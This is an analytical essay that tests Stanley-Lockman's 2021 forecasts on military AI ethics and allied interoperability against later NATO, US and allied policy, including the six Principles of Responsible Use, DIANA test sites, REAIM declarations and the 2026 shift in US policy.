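She also expected staffing problems, because few people understand both the technology and defence policy, and the governments that employ them may be unwilling to send them abroad for years. Short postings would be easier for governments to accept. If shared testing became expensive, EU countries might also prefer to spend the money on European sites, as part of their effort to depend less on others.

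### Ethics before research, or alongside it?

Stanley-Lockman draws on *NATO-Mation*, a 2020 study for the NATO Defense College, for her advice to begin with low-stakes projects and expand from there, and for her observation that most centres of AI research are in allied and partner countries. The college lists the study as by Andrea Gilli "with" Mauro Gilli, Ann-Sophie Leonard and Stanley-Lockman, but does not say who wrote which part, so nothing in it can safely be credited to her individually. Her notes in the *Toolbox* cite it under Andrea Gilli's name alone.

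In his foreword to the study by Gilli and colleagues, General Lanata liked its approach and compared it with his own command's motto, "Start Small, Think Big, and Scale Up". He wanted NATO to show the value of AI early by buying commercial systems that already worked, and to reorganise itself with speed as the main aim. He warned political leaders that ethical reflection must not slow exploration and research, but he also asked for "informed trust" in machines, rather than blind faith, and for decision-making that respected the alliance's legal obligations and ethical principles.

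In her ethics report, Stanley-Lockman wrote that many allies wanted to settle on a firm approach to ethical risk before they invested in AI capabilities, even purely defensive ones. If she was right, the lack of an ethics policy was holding these governments back, and the Pentagon could do more to speed them up by helping them write one than by urging them to hurry.

But she gives no source for what "many allies" wanted, and in the report's conclusion she says that many were "certainly" investing already, if in a piecemeal way. She and Lanata also disagree less than it first appears, because he was talking about exploration and research, and she was talking about developing capabilities for use. A ministry can pay for experiments while its lawyers are still working on the rules. The Australian checklist would allow this, because developers fill it in as they build. The ministry would have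 to choose between speed and caution only if an answer on the checklist was bad enough to stop the project.

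## What have NATO and the allies done since 2021, and does it bear her out?

On 21 October 2021, two months after Stanley-Lockman's reports came out, the defence ministers of NATO's thirty members agreed the alliance's first AI strategy. They committed to six Principles of Responsible Use, which cover any AI they develop or consider deploying. NATO described the principles as "aimed at providing coherence for both NATO and Allies to enable interoperability", which is close to her argument that allies need compatible rules for their forces to work together.

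The principles resemble the five American ones, and some of the wording is nearly identical.

| NATO principle | What it asks for | Main difference from the American version |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI that complies with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply | The Pentagon treats law as the basis for its principles and does not list it as one |
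| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Little difference |
| Explainability and traceability | AI that people can understand to an appropriate degree, with methods and sources open to review | NATO adds explainability and allows the checks to be NATO's, a member's or both |
| Reliability | Explicit, well-defined uses, with testing for safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life | NATO has "robustness" where the Pentagon has "effectiveness", and mentions certification |
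| Governability | The ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a misbehaving system | NATO adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| Bias mitigation | Active steps to minimise unintended bias | NATO mentions data sets as well as applications |

The word "appropriate" gives each government a lot of discretion. In the invented coalition, Arden could check its own program, decide that it was "appropriately" understandable, refuse to show Brevia the training records, and still comply with all six principles. The ministers plainly shared Stanley-Lockman's worry, but their agreement is not evidence that coalitions suffer without common principles.

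It is unclear whether Stanley-Lockman had any part in NATO's AI strategy. On 25 October 2021 the alliance's magazine, NATO Review, published "An Artificial Intelligence Strategy for NATO". Other writers commonly credit the article to her and Edward Hunter Christie, but the NATO Library's list gives no authors. An Aspen Institute biography (2021) describes Christie as a former NATO official and the lead consultant on the strategy. PRIO's profile of Stanley-Lockman mentions no NATO post, but it may be older than the strategy. NATO's decisions therefore cannot safely be credited to her, but they can be used to test what she expected.

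### From principles to checks

In October 2022 the ministers set up a Data and AI Review Board to turn the principles into practical tools. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board's main task was to develop a certification standard, which NATO described as a "process standard", meaning a standard for how developers do their work.

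A standard like this could help with the quarrel between Arden and Brevia. An inspector could confirm that Arden's supplier had documented its training data and tested the program properly, without the supplier having to hand the records to a foreign government. Brevia's lawyers would have to trust the inspector, and they would still need their own test of how well the program recognises vehicles in Brevia's sector.

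The board began drafting an AI certification standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO does not appear to have published the standard. In May 2024 Nguyen, an adviser at NATO headquarters, listed standards and toolkits among the board's tasks but did not mention a finished standard (*Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, 2024). Two months later, NATO wrote in its revised AI strategy that it still needed to develop recommended practices for testing and certifying AI.

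One study suggests more progress. In *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, which is based partly on interviews with senior officials in Brussels, Herzog and Kunertova (2024) wrote that a "NATO Responsible AI User certification" now backed the strategy. They did not explain what it certified, and elsewhere in the article they wrote that the board had been set up to begin work on a standard. The name suggests a qualification for people who use AI rather than approval of a system.

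Even after the board issues a finished standard, only NATO's own commands and agencies would have to comply with it. The people running their AI projects must also periodically assess themselves against the principles. Member governments may use the tools or ignore them. This seriously limits what the board can do for interoperability, since most of the troops, weapons and software in a NATO operation belong to the members.

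The revised strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles and put more emphasis on speed. It called for "measurable steps" to bring AI into members' forces through NATO's defence planning process, in which the allies agree targets for what each will provide. The tools for responsible use remained voluntary, so a government could have a target for adopting AI but none for checking it.

The pressure for speed grew at the Hague summit in June 2025, where leaders endorsed a plan to adopt new technology of all kinds, generally within 24 months. That is very quick for militaries, whose innovation cycles Herzog and Kunertova measured in years, compared with months for commercial ones. The limit could leave less time for the kind of testing Stanley-Lockman wanted. A navy that starts such a project in spring has at most two winters to test the software in ice and bad light. If it fails in the first,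 only one remains to test the repair.

General Lanata's warning that ethics must not slow research has thus gained considerable support. The ministers told the Review Board not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". But they also expected the board's work to produce more reliable systems, so they did not think they always had to choose between speed and care.

### Testing and data

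NATO has followed Stanley-Lockman's practical advice most closely on test sites. Its Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), announced in June 2021, helps young companies develop technology for military and civilian use. By spring 2024 it had more than a hundred accredited test centres. The allies planned in the revised strategy to use this network for testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) across the alliance. They wanted facilities where AI could be tested under varied technical and operational conditions. Stanley-Lockman had wanted to move tests between countries' ranges for much the same reason.

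The network serves a somewhat different purpose, though. Herzog and Kunertova describe the centres as places for innovators to use. A start-up can prove its own product there, but a ministry that wants to find out whether an ally's product is any good needs access to software that somebody else owns. The network gives allies more than a hundred places to test, but does not oblige anyone to share the results. DIANA's budget was also only €50 million, against more than $4 billion for DARPA, the American defence research agency that NATO staff compared it with.

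Her suggestion about reusing exercise data has held up better. The Portuguese exercise she picked out in 2021 is part of a series called REPMUS, which Nguyen named in May 2024 as a possible source for a shared collection of underwater data. The collection would be part of a wider data-sharing pilot, which NATO wanted to start with public and unclassified material. One possible version would combine ships' identification signals, satellite images, and radar and sonar recordings.

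This resembles Stanley-Lockman's advice to begin with the least sensitive data, and it uses the same exercises. But Nguyen listed it under "planned next steps" five years after the exercise in her example. NATO was still looking for countries willing to contribute, and in the same presentation Nguyen also named the shortage of good data as one of the main obstacles to using AI. Stanley-Lockman was right about the opportunity, and also right to doubt that countries would provide much data just because they had signed up to share it.

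NATO has since tried to make its wider digital work more consistent. In January 2026 it published a digital strategy meant to guide investment and governance across the alliance, with compatible and secure infrastructure among its goals. Common ethical principles are of little use if allied headquarters cannot exchange files. CEPA, a think tank that studies European and transatlantic policy, had urged NATO to close a "say/do" gap between its plans for shared cloud systems and its practice.

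### Have the allies converged?

On paper, the allies' actions since 2021 bear her out. Several governments that had published little by then have since published much more. In June 2022 Britain's defence ministry issued an AI strategy and a policy with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. All except the first have close American counterparts. The British also kept the word "harm", which the Pentagon had cut from its own advisers' draft. In November 2024 the ministry issued a detailed internal directive on how its staff should develop and use AI.

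Canada's *Stratégie d’intelligence artificielle du MDN et des FAC* (2024) commits the Department of National Defence and the armed forces to adopting AI in an integrated way by 2030. The Netherlands has moved furthest from where she placed it, in her bottom group. Eighteen months after her report, it hosted the first international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and launched the global commission (GC REAIM) that produced *Responsible by Design* (2025). Some of this must be new work, but it also suggests that the Dutch were thinking harder about the subject in 2021 than their publications showed.

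Stanley-Lockman had expected NATO to help its members converge. *NATO and artificial intelligence*, a book chapter published in December 2021, also discussed the alliance as a place where members could build consensus and common approaches. NATO has helped them agree on vocabulary. By April 2024 it had also published principles for autonomous systems, quantum technologies, and biotechnology and human enhancement.

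It is much harder to know whether governments behave more alike. Herzog and Kunertova note that NATO has neither the capacity nor the mandate to check whether its members follow its standards, so success depends entirely on national authorities. They add that members who ignored the principles would damage NATO's credibility. The British directive is better evidence of convergence than anything the board has published, because a ministry can discipline its own officials.

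Interoperability was also only one motive for the principles. Herzog and Kunertova found that NATO officials worried about civilian researchers who regarded defence work as unethical. In October 2022 a group of robot makers including Boston Dynamics pledged not to weaponise their products, and NATO wanted to show companies that it was a trustworthy customer. Some of the convergence may therefore have come more from the need to attract researchers and companies than from fear that allied forces could not work together.

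### American leadership

The United States led for several years, much as Stanley-Lockman had hoped. NATO's principles followed American wording closely. In June 2022 the Pentagon published a responsible AI implementation pathway that gave its offices specific tasks. At the Dutch summit in February 2023 the State Department introduced a political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy, which more than fifty countries eventually endorsed. That November the Pentagon released a toolkit to help officials build safe and ethical AI. In late 2024 Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that the Pentagon had published or was preparing versions of the toolkit for other users, including foreign allies.

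This was the kind of toolkit she had asked for. A ministry in another country could take the American questions, drop any that did not fit its own law, and start work without writing a guide from scratch.

American policy then changed sharply. In an AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth kept the phrase "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. He rejected what he called "utopian idealism", wanted models without "ideological" tuning or supplier limits on lawful military uses, and told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

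A month later, at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on military AI. The United States and China did not, although the United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits. At least five of the six allies in Stanley-Lockman's comparison endorsed the declaration: Britain, France, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands.

The declaration is not binding, and refusing to sign it does not show that American forces use AI less carefully than British ones. American troops are still bound by the law of armed conflict, and the department still has rules on testing. But her hope for American leadership depended on a policy that she had treated as fairly settled and that a new administration could reverse. She had mostly pictured allies lagging behind Washington or setting stricter limits because of their own laws, but by 2026 much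 of the gap came from Washington's own change of direction.

This makes her main argument more important, even though it counts against her forecast. Suppose a British officer receives a target list from American software whose supplier had to permit any lawful use. British policy may require the officer to understand the system's limits before relying on it, but the American contract may contain no information about them. The two governments would have to resolve this between themselves, since neither NATO's principles nor the declaration would resolve it.

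### Sovereignty

Stanley-Lockman thought national control of technology was the most likely source of friction with Washington, and she was right that the issue would persist. In April 2023 President Macron warned Europeans against becoming "America's followers". He was talking about foreign policy, particularly Taiwan, but the French have a similar worry about depending on American technology. Herzog and Kunertova feared that the tension between American technological leadership and European calls for sovereignty might harm the alliance's cohesion. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use AI from Mistral, a French company.

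She had also expected EU countries to prefer European test sites if shared testing became expensive, but the evidence on this is indirect. The European Defence Agency opened an innovation hub in May 2022, while NATO was still building DIANA. Herzog and Kunertova urged the two organisations to avoid duplicating work.

But the wish for independence has not stopped allies from buying American technology. In March 2025, NATO bought the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other battlefield data for commanders, from the American company Palantir. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a presentation by the officer leading the Maven task force at NATO's military headquarters, began with the need for interoperability among 32 members. It also included a video on integrating European technology, which suggests that the system can accommodate some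 European products.

A shared purchase avoids part of the problem Stanley-Lockman described. If everyone at a headquarters uses the same program, Brevia does not have to decide whether to trust Arden's. Brevia's government can ask its questions before NATO buys, and the other members can use the answers too. In this case, joint procurement moved faster than most of the methods she had preferred. But it also increases dependence on one American supplier, which the French had wanted to avoid.

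### Beyond autonomous weapons

Her decision to study military AI beyond lethal autonomous weapons looks better now than it did in 2021. NATO's principles apply to all types of AI application. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain and requested a report focused on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. This gave diplomats a separate track for the subject she thought they had neglected.

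Armed forces were also using much more of this software. NATO Allied Command Transformation has an assistant called AIDA, which answers staff officers' questions using hundreds of thousands of files on NATO's classified network. It finds relevant documents, then writes an answer that cites them. The command plans to add document drafting, and eventually teams of AI agents that do research and prepare briefings for each officer.

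The boundary she drew has become harder to defend, though. In January 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapons and required weapons that contain AI to be consistent with its ethical principles for AI, so the two subjects she had kept apart now overlap in American policy. Maven blurs the boundary in practice, because it can influence whom soldiers attack without firing anything, and a commander may act on its output within minutes. Attention has spread beyond autonomous weapons, as she wanted, but much of it has gone to software that helps people choose targets, where her distinction was always weakest.

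### Are general principles enough?

By 2025, critics often said that military AI principles were too general to guide anyone in a particular situation. For example, suppose an officer asks AIDA whether the bridges on a route can carry a 60-tonne tank. It answers yes and cites an engineering survey, so the answer is traceable. But the survey dates from 2009, and floods have since weakened one of the bridges. The principles include traceability and reliability but don't specify how old a source may be before the assistant should warn its user. A bridge engineer would have to set that rule.

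General-purpose models make this harder. NATO's reliability principle calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases", and NATO acknowledged in 2024 that newer models can perform many complex tasks. Answering questions from a fixed set of files is fairly well defined, but conducting research and preparing whatever an officer needs is much less so, and testers cannot try every request in advance.

One response is to consider how ethical principles apply to particular uses, as *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) does for three cases. The paper describes NATO's approach as relatively similar to the American one. For decision support, it stresses that humans are ultimately responsible for outcomes and that reliable systems need meaningful monitoring. Someone fielding reconnaissance software would still have to decide who watches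 for errors and how many are too many. The Australian checklist that Stanley-Lockman admired had asked developers for this kind of detail five years earlier.

A shared baseline still helps. NATO presented its principles as a foundation for more detailed practices, not a substitute for them. The principles give a Dutch lawyer and a Canadian engineer the same six headings to start from, and a small ministry with no AI policy something to put in its first contract. They also make it harder for a supplier to dismiss a request for training records as one country's eccentricity. But most of the benefit depends on someone writing the detailed practices, and NATO gave that job to a board whose main standard was due in 2023.
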